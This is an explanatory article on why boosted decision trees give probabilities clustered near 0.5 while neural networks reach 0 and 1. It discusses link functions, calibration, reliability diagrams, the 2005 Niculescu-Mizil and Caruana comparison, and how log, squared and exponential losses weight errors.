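# Why neural-network outputs cluster near 0 and 1 while boosted decision trees cluster near 0.5: loss functions and predicted confidence

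## Background: scores, probabilities and calibration

A classifier is a computer model that learns from examples to assign new cases to classes, such as emails to "spam" or "not spam". Most classifiers also output a probability, such as a 0.97 probability that an email is spam. Two classifiers that learn from the same examples can rank new cases from least to most likely almost equally well and still produce very different probabilities. *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten learning methods on eight problems. Boosted decision trees, which combine the votes of many small models, gave probabilities almost entirely in the middle of the scale from 0 to 1. Probabilities from neural networks covered the whole scale and reached its ends on problems where the classes were well separated. This difference may come from the loss function,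 the measure of error that training reduces, since the two kinds of model usually have different ones. A classifier's probabilities also depend on the formula that converts its raw output into a probability, how flexible the model is, and how long training runs.

### From score to probability

A binary classifier assigns cases to one of two classes, conventionally called positive (the email is spam, the tumour is malignant) and negative. For each case it computes a score, a raw number that rises with the evidence for the positive class and may span any range. The score is enough for a yes-or-no answer. By default, scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, uses a cutoff of 0 for scores or 0.5 for probabilities. Converting a score to a probability requires a formula that relates the two, called a link function. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*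 defines it as a map from probabilities to scores, while Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, describe link functions that map a model's outputs to the interval from 0 to 1. The difference in direction matters little as long as the function can be inverted.

The commonest link works with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so that 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of that ratio:

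log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

It is 0 at p = 0.5, negative below that, and grows without bound as p nears 1. Solving for p gives the logistic function, or sigmoid, where s is a score in log-odds:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The logistic function converts scores of 0, 2 and 5 to probabilities of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.993, and scores of −2 and −5 to 0.12 and 0.007. Its curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. Going from a score of 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the probability, while going from 5 to 7 adds less than 0.006. No finite score gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

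Other links turn the same scores into different probabilities. A support vector machine scores a case by its signed distance from the boundary between the classes. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana rescaled these scores linearly, so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. If the scores run from −10 to 10, this rescaling turns a score of 5 into 0.75, while the logistic function turns it into 0.993. Both formulas rise with the score, so they leave the cases in the same order, but neither guarantees a correct probability. The logistic function gives the right probability only if the score is the log-odds of the positive class.

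### Trees, ensembles and neural networks

A decision tree reaches its output through a chain of questions, such as whether the patient is over 60 and then whether a blood value exceeds some limit. Training grows the tree from the top, choosing at each step the question that best separates positive from negative examples. Each chain ends in a leaf, and the share of positive examples in that leaf can serve as the probability. A stump is a tree with a single question.

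An ensemble combines many models into one. Bagging trains each tree on a different random sample of the examples and averages the outputs. Boosting trains trees or stumps one after another, each time giving more weight to the examples the earlier ones got wrong, and in its classic form takes a weighted vote. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana point out that averaging pulls predictions away from 0 and 1. If the right answer for a case is 0, a bagged ensemble can output 0 only when every tree does, so any noise among the trees raises the average above 0.

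A neural network passes a case's attributes through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear function, and training adjusts the weights. For a binary problem, the last layer usually produces one score, and a sigmoid output unit applies the logistic function to it, so the link from score to probability is part of the model from the start. With more than two classes, the network computes one score per class, and softmax replaces the sigmoid. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1. For two classes, softmax is equivalent to the logistic function of the difference between the two scores.

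All these models learn from training data, which are examples with known classes, usually by reducing a loss such as squared error, log loss or exponential loss. Held-out data are labelled examples not used to train the model, and are used to measure how it performs on new cases. The distinction matters most when the training data are separable, meaning that a model can classify all of them without error. Separability depends on the model as well as the data. A deep tree or a large network may separate data that a stump cannot, even if it does so by memorising chance patterns in the sample.

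Suppose every negative training example scores below 3 and every positive one scores above 3. A logistic curve fitted to those examples fits them better the steeper it gets, and in the limit it jumps from 0 to 1 at a score of 3. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana give this as a reason to fit such curves on held-out data, where the classes normally overlap.

### Calibration and sharpness

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of the cases to which it gives 0.8, about 80% should turn out positive, to take the example that Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, use. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, state the condition formally. With f(X) for the predicted probability of a case X, and Y for its class, it reads:

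P(Y = positive | f(X) = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Calibration is a property of groups of cases. A single case with a prediction of 0.7 turns out either positive or negative, so the prediction misses by either 0.3 or 0.7. But if ten cases each have a prediction of 0.7 and seven of them are positive, those ten predictions are perfectly calibrated, as Lane (2025) explains in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*.

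If 30% of emails are spam, a model that gives every email a probability of 0.30 is calibrated, but it cannot tell one email from another. Berta and colleagues use this point to argue against judging a model by its calibration alone. The constant prediction lacks sharpness, which is how far predictions lie from the base rate, the overall share of positive cases. *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a guide from the Met Office, the British weather service, describes sharpness in similar terms. *Forecast verification*, a website by meteorologists, describes it as a tendency to forecast probabilities near 0 or 1, and adds that a forecast can be sharp even if it is wrong. Sharpness can therefore be measured from the predictions alone, whereas measuring calibration also requires the outcomes.

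Predictions are overconfident when they are closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies. *Perioperative risk scores*, an article on risk in surgery, gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100% for patients of whom 75% have the complication, and a risk near 0% for patients of whom 25% have it. Predictions are underconfident when they are closer to 0.5 than the observed frequencies, such as a prediction of 0.65 for cases of which 90% are positive. Both extreme and moderate predictions can be well calibrated, as a prediction of 0.99 is if 99% of such cases are positive.

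The base rate is near the middle of the scale only when about half the cases are positive. For a disease that affects 3% of patients, predictions around 0.5 would be far above the base rate and would overstate nearly everyone's risk.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows these errors. It groups the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots the observed share of positive cases in each bin against the mean prediction. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. A point above the diagonal means that the probabilities in that bin were too low, and a point below it means that they were too high.

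Weather forecasters have long kept such tables. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce one from 1920 that covers 123 forecasts of rain. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49% (53%), which puts that point a little above the diagonal. The two highest bins held one forecast each, and it rained both times, so their observed frequency of 100% is weak evidence of calibration.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases, half of them positive:

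| Bin | Cases | Mean prediction | Positive cases | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 100 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 200 | 0.35 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 200 | 0.45 | 66 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 134 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.65 | 180 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 98 | 0.98 |

The three points left of 0.5 lie below the diagonal and the three to the right lie above it. From left to right, the observed frequency rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so the curve is S-shaped.

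A calibrated model for the same six groups would predict 0.02, 0.10, 0.33, 0.67, 0.90 and 0.98, and all its points would lie on the diagonal. Replacing those predictions with the ones in the table doesn't change the outcomes, so each point keeps its height and moves sideways towards 0.5. The low points move right, below the diagonal, and the high points move left, above it, which produces the S.

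The curve bends because the predictions are squeezed unevenly; an even squeeze would produce a steeper straight line. The two lowest groups differ by 0.08 in observed frequency and the two middle groups by 0.34, though the predictions in each pair are 0.10 apart. Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reading the diagram sideways this way, since a modeller can change the predictions but not the outcomes. In an overconfident model, the points have moved outwards instead, and the curve tends to be steep at the ends and flat in the middle.

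The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across the bins, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. In the invented example it is 0.194, but the value generally depends on the choice of bins.

### Why the probability matters as well as the ranking

A ranking is enough for someone who wants to inspect the hundred most suspicious emails. It is not enough for decisions in which the two kinds of error have different costs. The rule for such decisions, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out, is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a correct decision costs nothing, a false positive costs A and a false negative costs B. Treating a case with probability p as positive then costs (1 − p) × A on average, and treating it as negative costs p × B. It pays to treat the case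 as positive when

p > A / (A + B)

If a false positive is four times as harmful as a false negative, the threshold is 0.8, and in the reverse case it is 0.2. Elkan gives the example of a bank, which can rationally refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common threshold for the more extensive operation is 10%, which accepts up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour.

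The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one. It does not measure whether the probabilities themselves are accurate. Dividing every probability from the tumour model by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, as Van Calster and colleagues note, but no patient would then reach the 10% threshold.

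Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a less contrived case from practice, in which an earlier study compared two models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on 2 million British patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776. At a threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham would select 206 because it overestimated the risk.

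One could leave the probabilities uncorrected and search for the cut-off that works best for the given misclassification costs. Elkan suggests this for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that tends to rank cases correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. But Silva Filho and colleagues observe that the search must be repeated whenever the costs change, whereas correcting the probabilities once works for all costs.

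In the invented table, a threshold of 0.5 works well because the pull towards the middle doesn't move any group across 0.5. If the cases were patients, a surgeon using a threshold of 0.1 would operate on all 1,000, including the 100 in the lowest bin, of whom 2 have the disease. With a threshold of 0.8, the surgeon would operate on nobody, although 278 of the 300 patients in the top two bins have the disease.

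## The 2005 comparison of ten learning methods

The contrast between boosted trees and neural networks comes from a comparison that Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, then both at Cornell University, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2005. They wanted to know which methods give good probabilities without correction and which need it. They did not vary the loss function, so the study is stronger evidence for the pattern than for its cause.

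### Design

The ten methods were boosted trees, boosted stumps, bagged trees, random forests, single decision trees, neural networks, support vector machines, logistic regression, naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours. A random forest is a set of bagged trees in which each question must use an attribute from a random subset. Logistic regression applies the logistic function to a single weighted sum of the attributes. K-nearest neighbours predicts from the most similar training cases.

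The eight problems all had two classes:

| Problem | Positive class or field | Attributes | Test cases | Positive cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT | high income, from census records | 14 | 35,222 | 25% |
| COV_TYPE | the largest class of forest cover | 54 | 25,000 | 36% |
| LETTER.P1 | the letter O | 16 | 14,000 | 3% |
| LETTER.P2 | the letters A to M | 16 | 14,000 | 53% |
| MEDIS | medicine | 63 | 8,199 | 11% |
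| MG | medicine | 124 | 12,807 | 17% |
| SLAC | particle physics | 59 | 25,000 | 50% |
| HS | one class of soybean field | 200 | 4,366 | 24% |

On each problem, every model was trained on the same 4,000 cases. Another 1,000 cases were used to fit two corrections to the model's output. Platt scaling passes the output through a fitted logistic curve, and isotonic regression passes it through a fitted rising step function.

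Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained many variants of each method, including ten styles of decision tree, networks of many sizes and support vector machines with many kernels (functions that measure how similar two cases are). For the histograms and reliability diagrams, they picked the variant of each method with the best calibration before or after correction, so a network of arbitrary size, for example, might have looked worse.

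### The shape of the predictions

Boosted trees' predictions stayed mostly in the middle of the scale on every problem except LETTER.P1. Only 3% of cases in that problem are positive, so a calibrated model would have to predict values close to 0 for most cases. Some of the boosted trees' predictions approached 0 there, but the number of predictions dropped sharply just above 0.

The reliability diagrams had the S shape of underconfident predictions on every problem except ADULT, seven of the eight. Boosting overfits on ADULT, meaning it starts to learn chance patterns in the training data, so the best model there had only four trees, one from each round of boosting. In *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, a companion paper first presented in 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012) ran boosting for 1,024 rounds on the same eight problems, and all eight diagrams were S-shaped.

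Boosted stumps and support vector machines behaved like boosted trees, and the stumps crowded the centre most of all.

Naive Bayes had the opposite fault. It pushed predictions too far towards 0 and 1 because it treats attributes as independent within each class. Suppose that positive and negative cases are equally common and that two attributes each favour the positive class by 4 to 1. Naive Bayes multiplies the two to get odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If the second attribute duplicates the first, the correct odds are still 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. This double counting reverses the S-shaped curve in the reliability diagram. The scikit-learn documentation page *Probability calibration* shows the same behaviour on artificial data with two redundant attributes. Naive Bayes estimates how attributes are distributed within each class and doesn't minimise a loss on its predicted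 probabilities, so extreme predictions alone are weak evidence about the loss function.

For neural networks, the points followed the diagonal closely, and a correction seemed to help a little only on COV_TYPE. Logistic regression and bagged trees gave similar results, although bagged trees gained slightly from correction on MEDIS and LETTER.P2. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana were not surprised by the result for logistic regression but found the one for bagged trees interesting. If the average of many trees is calibrated, then single trees must also be about right on average. But any one tree depends so heavily on its training sample that its own probabilities are poor.

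Random forests fell in between, with good calibration on some problems, poor calibration on LETTER.P2 and a milder S shape on several others. Each split in a random forest can use only some of the attributes, so the trees vary more than ordinary bagged trees do, and averaging them pulls predictions further from 0 and 1. The scikit-learn documentation still quotes this explanation from the 2005 paper. In its example, a random forest's predictions peak at about 0.2 and 0.9 and are very rarely close to 0 or 1.

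### Where the networks' extreme values came from

A network that often predicts 0.99 may be overconfident, or the problem may be easy. For the 2005 networks, both the reliability diagrams and the histograms suggest the second explanation. The histograms of the networks' uncorrected predictions looked like those of boosted trees after Platt scaling. This agreement between two such different methods gave Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana confidence that the histograms reflected the problems themselves. On the LETTER problems and HS, the classes are well defined and few cases fall between them. On SLAC, the classes overlap heavily, so most cases remain uncertain and a good model has no grounds for predicting values near 0 or 1.

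The companion paper's results for boosted trees fit this account. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana measure log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the outcome that occurred. Their reported losses fell by 63% on LETTER.P2 and 41% on HS after Platt scaling, but by only 5% on SLAC. Squeezing predictions towards the middle raises the loss much more where the correct probabilities are extreme than where they are moderate.

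The networks also had an advantage in their construction. Their output unit applied a sigmoid (logistic) function, which the raw boosted trees lacked. This makes a network resemble a boosted model or support vector machine after Platt scaling, except that the network learns its weights from the training data, while Platt scaling fits its curve afterwards on separate cases.

The study's results are hard to attribute to the loss function alone. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana don't name the loss they used to train the networks, and the networks also differed from the boosted trees in the link function and the type of model.

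### The numbers behind the central cluster

For the boosted trees, the number in the histograms was a vote share. The companion paper gives the formula

f(x) = Σ αₜhₜ(x) / Σ αₜ

where hₜ(x) is 1 if tree t votes for the positive class and 0 if it votes against, and αₜ is the weight of that tree's vote. If trees with 70% of the total weight vote "positive", the vote share is 0.70. It measures agreement among the trees, and nothing in the formula makes it equal to the chance that the case is positive. Trees can split 70 to 30 over a case that is almost certainly positive.

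The linear rescaling of the support vector machines' scores was even cruder. In a footnote to the companion paper, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana call it a poor way to scale the scores and say they used it only as a baseline. The lowest and highest scores determine the whole scale. If nearly all scores lie between −3 and 3, but one case scores −10 and another 10, then a score of 3 becomes 0.65 and nearly every prediction ends up between 0.35 and 0.65. The rescaling could therefore have caused at least part of the central cluster for support vector machines.

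Caruana, Karampatziakis and Yessenalina (2008) write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Supervised Learning in High Dimensions* that the outputs of neural networks, logistic regression, bagged trees and random forests can be interpreted as probabilities, while common implementations of boosting and support vector machines are not designed to predict probabilities. Boosted trees, boosted stumps and support vector machines had the strongest central clusters in the 2005 comparison.

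### The explanation by margins

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana noted that these three methods also tend to produce large margins. A support vector machine searches for the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest training cases. In boosting, the margin of a case is the weighted share of votes for its correct class minus the share against it. A positive case with a vote share of 0.70 has a margin of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

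The companion paper argues, following 1998 work by Robert Schapire and colleagues, that AdaBoost, the classic boosting algorithm, gives up some margin on easy cases to gain margin on hard ones near the boundary. Easy cases should have vote shares near 0 or 1, so this trade moves their predictions towards 0.5. The paper adds that this agrees with the statistician Leo Breiman's description of boosting as an "equalizer".

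In the 2005 comparison, the evidence that maximizing the margin causes predictions to cluster near 0.5 is that the methods with this clustering were the maximum-margin methods. But they were also the methods without a built-in conversion to probabilities, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Random forests complicate the question further because they had a mild form of the same distortion, which Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana attribute to averaging.

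The companion paper comes closer to testing whether margins explain the cluster near 0.5. When boosted trees separate the training data completely, applying a logistic function to their weighted sum of votes pushes the predictions to 0 or 1. The trees and their weights don't change, so the margins stay the same. Margins may well explain why the vote shares cluster, but the predicted probabilities cluster near 0.5 only if the vote share is used as the probability.

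### Rankings before and after correction

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana used the 1,000 calibration cases to choose the best variant of each method, then measured that variant's squared error and log loss on the test set. They averaged the results over five trials on each problem. Before correction, random forests, bagged trees and neural networks gave the best probabilities. After correction, boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines did.

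Platt scaling greatly improved the predictions of boosted trees, boosted stumps, support vector machines and naive Bayes. It did not help bagged trees, and it made the neural networks slightly worse. The method works poorly on predictions that already lie on the diagonal, because a logistic curve over the range from 0 to 1 cannot reproduce a straight line. The errors occur mainly at the ends of the range, where scaling moved the networks' roughly correct predictions away from 0 and 1.

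Platt scaling normally leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so it cannot have improved the boosted trees' ranking of which cases were more likely to be positive. The trees must have already ranked the cases well, but on an unsuitable scale. An abstract that Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana presented to meteorologists in January 2005 supports this. It covers seven methods and seven problems, with 2,000 models per problem, and reports the same kind of reversal. Boosted trees and support vector machines had excellent accuracy and AUC even before correction, despite their poor calibration. Correction helped single decision trees and naive Bayes less, and they remained inferior.

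### How the results have held up

In *An Empirical Comparison of Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2006), Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil tested the same ten methods with a wider range of performance measures. Two years later, Caruana and colleagues criticised the 2006 study for using only 5,000 training cases per problem, even though COV_TYPE had more than 500,000 labelled cases, and for including no problem with more than 200 attributes. Both criticisms also apply to the 2005 study.

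In their own comparison, the researchers used 11 problems with 761 to 685,569 attributes and chose the best correction, or none, for each model. Random forests had the best average performance, followed by neural networks, boosted trees and support vector machines. On squared error alone, random forests and boosted trees were nearly tied. When the researchers resampled the results, random forests had a 33% chance of ranking first and boosted trees had a 31% chance. The lead of corrected boosted trees in 2005 may therefore have depended on that study's small, low-dimensional problems.

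The networks in the 2005 comparison were well calibrated, but Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that much deeper networks were overconfident.

The results for uncorrected boosted trees have also changed. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) ranked 21 classifiers by their uncorrected log loss on binary problems with tabular (spreadsheet-like) data. TabICL, a neural network pretrained for such data, came first with an average rank of 2.5. CatBoost, a modern library for boosted trees, came second with 3.8, while a plain neural network, naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours ranked lowest.

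Correction seldom improved CatBoost's log loss, perhaps partly because setting aside calibration cases left fewer for training. Berta and colleagues obtained a similar result with eight standard models, three of them boosted trees, on 104 binary problems. No correction consistently beat the uncorrected output across the benchmark. CatBoost converts its score to a probability with the logistic function instead of using a vote share. The poor results of uncorrected boosted trees in 2005 therefore apply to AdaBoost's vote share, not to boosted trees in general.

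## What each loss function asks a model to predict

AdaBoost minimizes exponential loss, while neural networks usually train on log loss or squared error. If these losses were lowest at different predicted probabilities for the same case, the choice of loss alone could make boosted trees cluster near 0.5 and neural networks near 0 and 1. We can check this by calculating which prediction has the lowest average loss under each loss function, given a case's true probability.

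### Three losses and their best predictions

Let p be the true probability that a case is positive and q the probability that a model predicts. The three losses for a single case are:

| Loss | Positive case | Negative case |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −log q | −log(1 − q) |
| Squared error | (1 − q)² | q² |
| Exponential loss | exp(−F) | exp(F) |

Exponential loss takes a score F, which can be any number, instead of a probability. A common form is exp(−yF), where y is 1 for a positive case and −1 for a negative one. A score of 2 gives a loss of 0.14 if the case is positive and 7.39 if it is negative.

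A model has to predict before anyone knows the outcome, so the relevant quantity is the expected loss, the average of the two entries weighted by p and 1 − p. For squared error this is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

If the positive class has probability p and the model predicts q, the slope of the expected squared error as q changes is 2(q − p). This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is at q = p. For expected log loss, the slope is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which has the same sign, so the minimum is also at q = p.

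Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, worked out the best score for exponential loss. The expected loss is p exp(−F) + (1 − p) exp(F), and its slope is zero when

p exp(−F) = (1 − p) exp(F)

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) exp(−F) gives exp(2F) = p / (1 − p), and hence

F = ½ log(p / (1 − p))

The best score is half the log-odds. Solving for p gives the link that recovers the probability:

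p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2F))

If p = 0.8, the odds are 4 and the best score is 0.69. The link converts that score back to 0.8, but the ordinary logistic function, which lacks the factor of 2, would convert it to 0.67.

A loss is proper if predicting the true probability minimizes its expected value, and strictly proper if no other prediction does. Log loss and squared error are strictly proper, and so is exponential loss when this link function converts its score to a probability.

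With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit each kind of case separately, training solves this small problem for every kind of case, so all three losses lead to the same probabilities. With exponential loss, for example, the best score for a case with p = 0.99 is 2.30, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99, so this loss doesn't favour moderate predictions. *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2016) reports the same agreement for a large family of losses in forecasting models with a fixed formula. The results converge as the data grow if the formula is correct.

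### Losses that distort the probabilities

Some losses have their lowest expected value at a prediction other than the true probability. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, give the example of absolute error, the distance between the prediction and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. If the true probability of a positive outcome is p = 0.6 and the model predicts q, the expected absolute error is 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q, which is lowest at q = 1. A flexible model trained on absolute error would predict 1 for every case more likely to be positive and 0 for every case more likely to be negative.

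Raising the distance between the prediction and the outcome to a power r gives a family of losses. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen show that only r = 2, squared error, is proper. For r above 1, the odds of the best prediction are the true odds raised to the power 1/(r − 1). If the true probability is 0.8, the best prediction is 0.67 for r = 3 and 0.94 for r = 1.5. An improper loss could therefore produce underconfident or overconfident predictions even with perfect data and a perfect model.

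Support vector machines train on hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yF). The score that minimises expected hinge loss is 1 when p is above 0.5 and −1 when p is below it. Cases with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99 therefore have the same best score, and no link can tell them apart. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) gives this as the reason the scores of support vector machines are not meaningful probabilities. Boosted trees and support vector machines had similar histograms in the 2005 comparison, but p can be recovered from the score that minimises the exponential loss used in boosting.

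The effect of squared error also depends on whether its input is a score or a probability. Friedman and colleagues consider squared error on the score, (y − F)², whose expected value is lowest at F = 2p − 1. A positive case (y = 1) with a score of 3 then has a loss of 4, the same as one with a score of −1, even though 3 is on the correct side. Squared error on a probability avoids this problem because a probability can't exceed 1.

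### The penalty for a confident mistake

To compare exponential loss with the other two, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen rewrite it as a loss on probabilities. Substituting F = ½ log(q / (1 − q)) gives

√((1 − q) / q) for a positive case, and √(q / (1 − q)) for a negative one.

The losses for a case that turns out negative are then:

| Predicted probability | Exponential loss | Log loss | Squared error |
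|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 9.95 | 4.61 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 31.61 | 6.91 | 0.998 |

Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change which prediction minimizes it, so how fast each loss grows is more informative than how large it is compared with the others. Raising the predicted probability of the wrong class from 0.99 to 0.999 roughly triples the exponential loss, raises log loss by half and adds less than 2% to squared error. Squared error can't exceed 1, while the other two have no upper limit.

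Exponential loss and log loss are nearly the same, apart from an added constant, when the model's score F is close to 0. Friedman and colleagues show that they agree to second order around F = 0, so their curves have the same slope and curvature there. As the score of a misclassified case moves farther from 0, exponential loss grows exponentially, while log loss grows roughly in proportion to the size of the score.

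Statisticians have disagreed about whether the larger penalty that exponential loss gives badly misclassified cases is a weakness. Peter Bühlmann and Torsten Hothorn preferred log loss partly because its slower growth seemed to make it more robust. Buja, Mease and Wyner (2007) replied in *Comment* that a binary outcome cannot be an outlier in the way a measured quantity can. They asked why a larger penalty should do harm, and they knew of no theory that favoured either loss. Their objection is strongest for flexible models with plenty of data. Wrong labels change the observed share of positives, and every proper loss is then minimised at that changed share. The size of the penalty can matter when the model is too rigid or there are too few data.

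### Which errors count most

The slope of the expected loss gives a more exact comparison. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen show that for any smooth proper loss it has the form

(q − p) × ω(q)

where ω(q) is a weight function that is never negative. Apart from constant factors, the weights are:

| Loss | Weight function ω(q) | Weight at 0.9 relative to 0.5 | Weight at 0.99 relative to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
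| Squared error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log loss | 1 / (q(1 − q)) | 2.8 | 25 |
| Exponential loss | 1 / (q(1 − q))^(3/2) | 4.6 | 127 |

The factor (q − p) fixes the best prediction at p, whatever the weights. The weight function determines how steeply the loss rises when the prediction is wrong. The slope of exponential loss is the slope of log loss multiplied by an extra factor, which is five times as large at a prediction of 0.99 as at 0.5. This extra factor depends on the prediction but not on the outcome, so exponential loss amounts to a reweighted log loss. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (Buzas, 2023) explores this kind of connection for a large class of losses that depend only on yF.

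If a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c, the decision threshold is c. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen show that a proper loss adds up the costs of wrong decisions over all thresholds c, weighting each threshold by ω(c).

If a model predicts probability q for a negative case, every decision threshold c below q wrongly classifies the case as positive, with a penalty of c. Giving every threshold a weight of 2 and integrating 2c from 0 to q yields q², the squared error. Weighting each threshold by 1 / (c(1 − c)) instead yields −log(1 − q), the log loss. Squared error therefore weights all thresholds equally, while log loss and exponential loss put most of their weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, where the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 can change a decision.

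### When the model cannot fit the truth

The weights affect the result when a model has to accept more error on one case to reduce the error on another. Suppose a model has one attribute x, which is 1 for half the cases and 3 for the rest, and its predicted log-odds must equal bx for some number b. The true probability is 0.9 at both values of x, so the true log-odds are log 9, or 2.20. No single b fits both values, because x = 1 requires b = 2.20 and x = 3 requires b = 0.73.

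Minimising each expected loss gives:

| Loss | Best b | Prediction at x = 1 | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential loss | 0.89 | 0.708 | 0.935 |
| Log loss | 1.02 | 0.735 | 0.955 |
| Squared error | 2.14 | 0.895 | 0.998 |
| True probability | – | 0.900 | 0.900 |

With log loss, for example, b must satisfy s(b) + 3s(3b) = 3.6, where s is the logistic function. The second term is multiplied by 3 because a change in b moves the log-odds three times as far at x = 3 as at x = 1.

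One in ten cases at x = 3 is negative. If b were 2.14, each of these negative cases would have an exponential loss of about 25 and a log loss of 6.4, but a squared error of just under 1. Squared error is therefore lowest at a value of b that makes the prediction for x = 1 almost exact and the prediction for x = 3 much too confident. The other two losses are lowest at a smaller b, which makes the prediction for x = 1 far too low.

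Exponential loss gives the most moderate predictions in this example, which might suggest that it generally pulls predictions towards 0.5. A different truth reverses the order. If the true probabilities are 0.5 at x = 1 and 0.99 at x = 3, the same model gives:

| Loss | Prediction at x = 1 | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential loss | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Log loss | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Squared error | 0.66 | 0.88 |
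| True probability | 0.50 | 0.99 |

In this case, exponential loss gives the most extreme predictions. It penalises low predictions for the nearly certain cases so heavily that the best b is larger, even though this makes predictions for the uncertain cases worse. The loss can widen or narrow the spread of predictions, depending on how the model fails to fit.

For some restricted models, the choice of loss doesn't affect the predictions. If a model must give every case in a group the same probability but can set that probability freely, every strictly proper loss is minimized at the group's share of positive cases. Friedman and colleagues point this out for exponential loss and the leaves of a decision tree. The losses lead to different results only when the predictions for different groups depend on each other, as they do here through b.

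Buja, Stuetzle and Shen compared two losses on medical records from 724 Pima women, some of whom had diabetes. They split the records at random into training and test sets 400 times. On half the splits they fitted logistic regression with log loss. On the other half they fitted a model of the same form with a proper loss that put most of its weight on high probabilities. When false positives carried 95% of the combined penalty for the two kinds of error, this tailored loss led to significantly lower penalties on the test sets. At 90% the advantage was borderline, and with equal penalties the tailored loss did slightly worse.

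The gain was therefore limited to the part of the scale that the loss emphasised. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen expected even less benefit for flexible models such as sums of shallow trees, because these can estimate the true probabilities more closely everywhere. By that reasoning, the choice between proper losses should matter more for logistic regression than for boosted trees or neural networks.

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* shows that when models are wrong, contain estimation error or draw on different information, the ranking of their forecasts generally depends on the loss function used to score them.

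### When a low loss implies calibration

A model can be calibrated without predicting the true probability for each case. For example, a model that always predicts the base rate is calibrated. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show that, under a strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its outputs lowers the expected loss. A relabelling is a rule that changes predictions based only on their values, such as changing every 0.7 to 0.6.

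Suppose that 60% of the cases with a prediction of 0.7 are positive. Their average squared error is 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.25. Changing the prediction to 0.6 lowers it to 0.24. A change like this lowers the error whenever a prediction differs from the fraction of its cases that are positive, so the two must be equal once no such change can lower the error.

In the example where the true probability is always 0.9, changing both predictions to 0.9 would lower all three losses. Training can't make that change because no value of b produces it. Minimising a proper loss therefore doesn't guarantee calibration, even if training finds the best model in the family.

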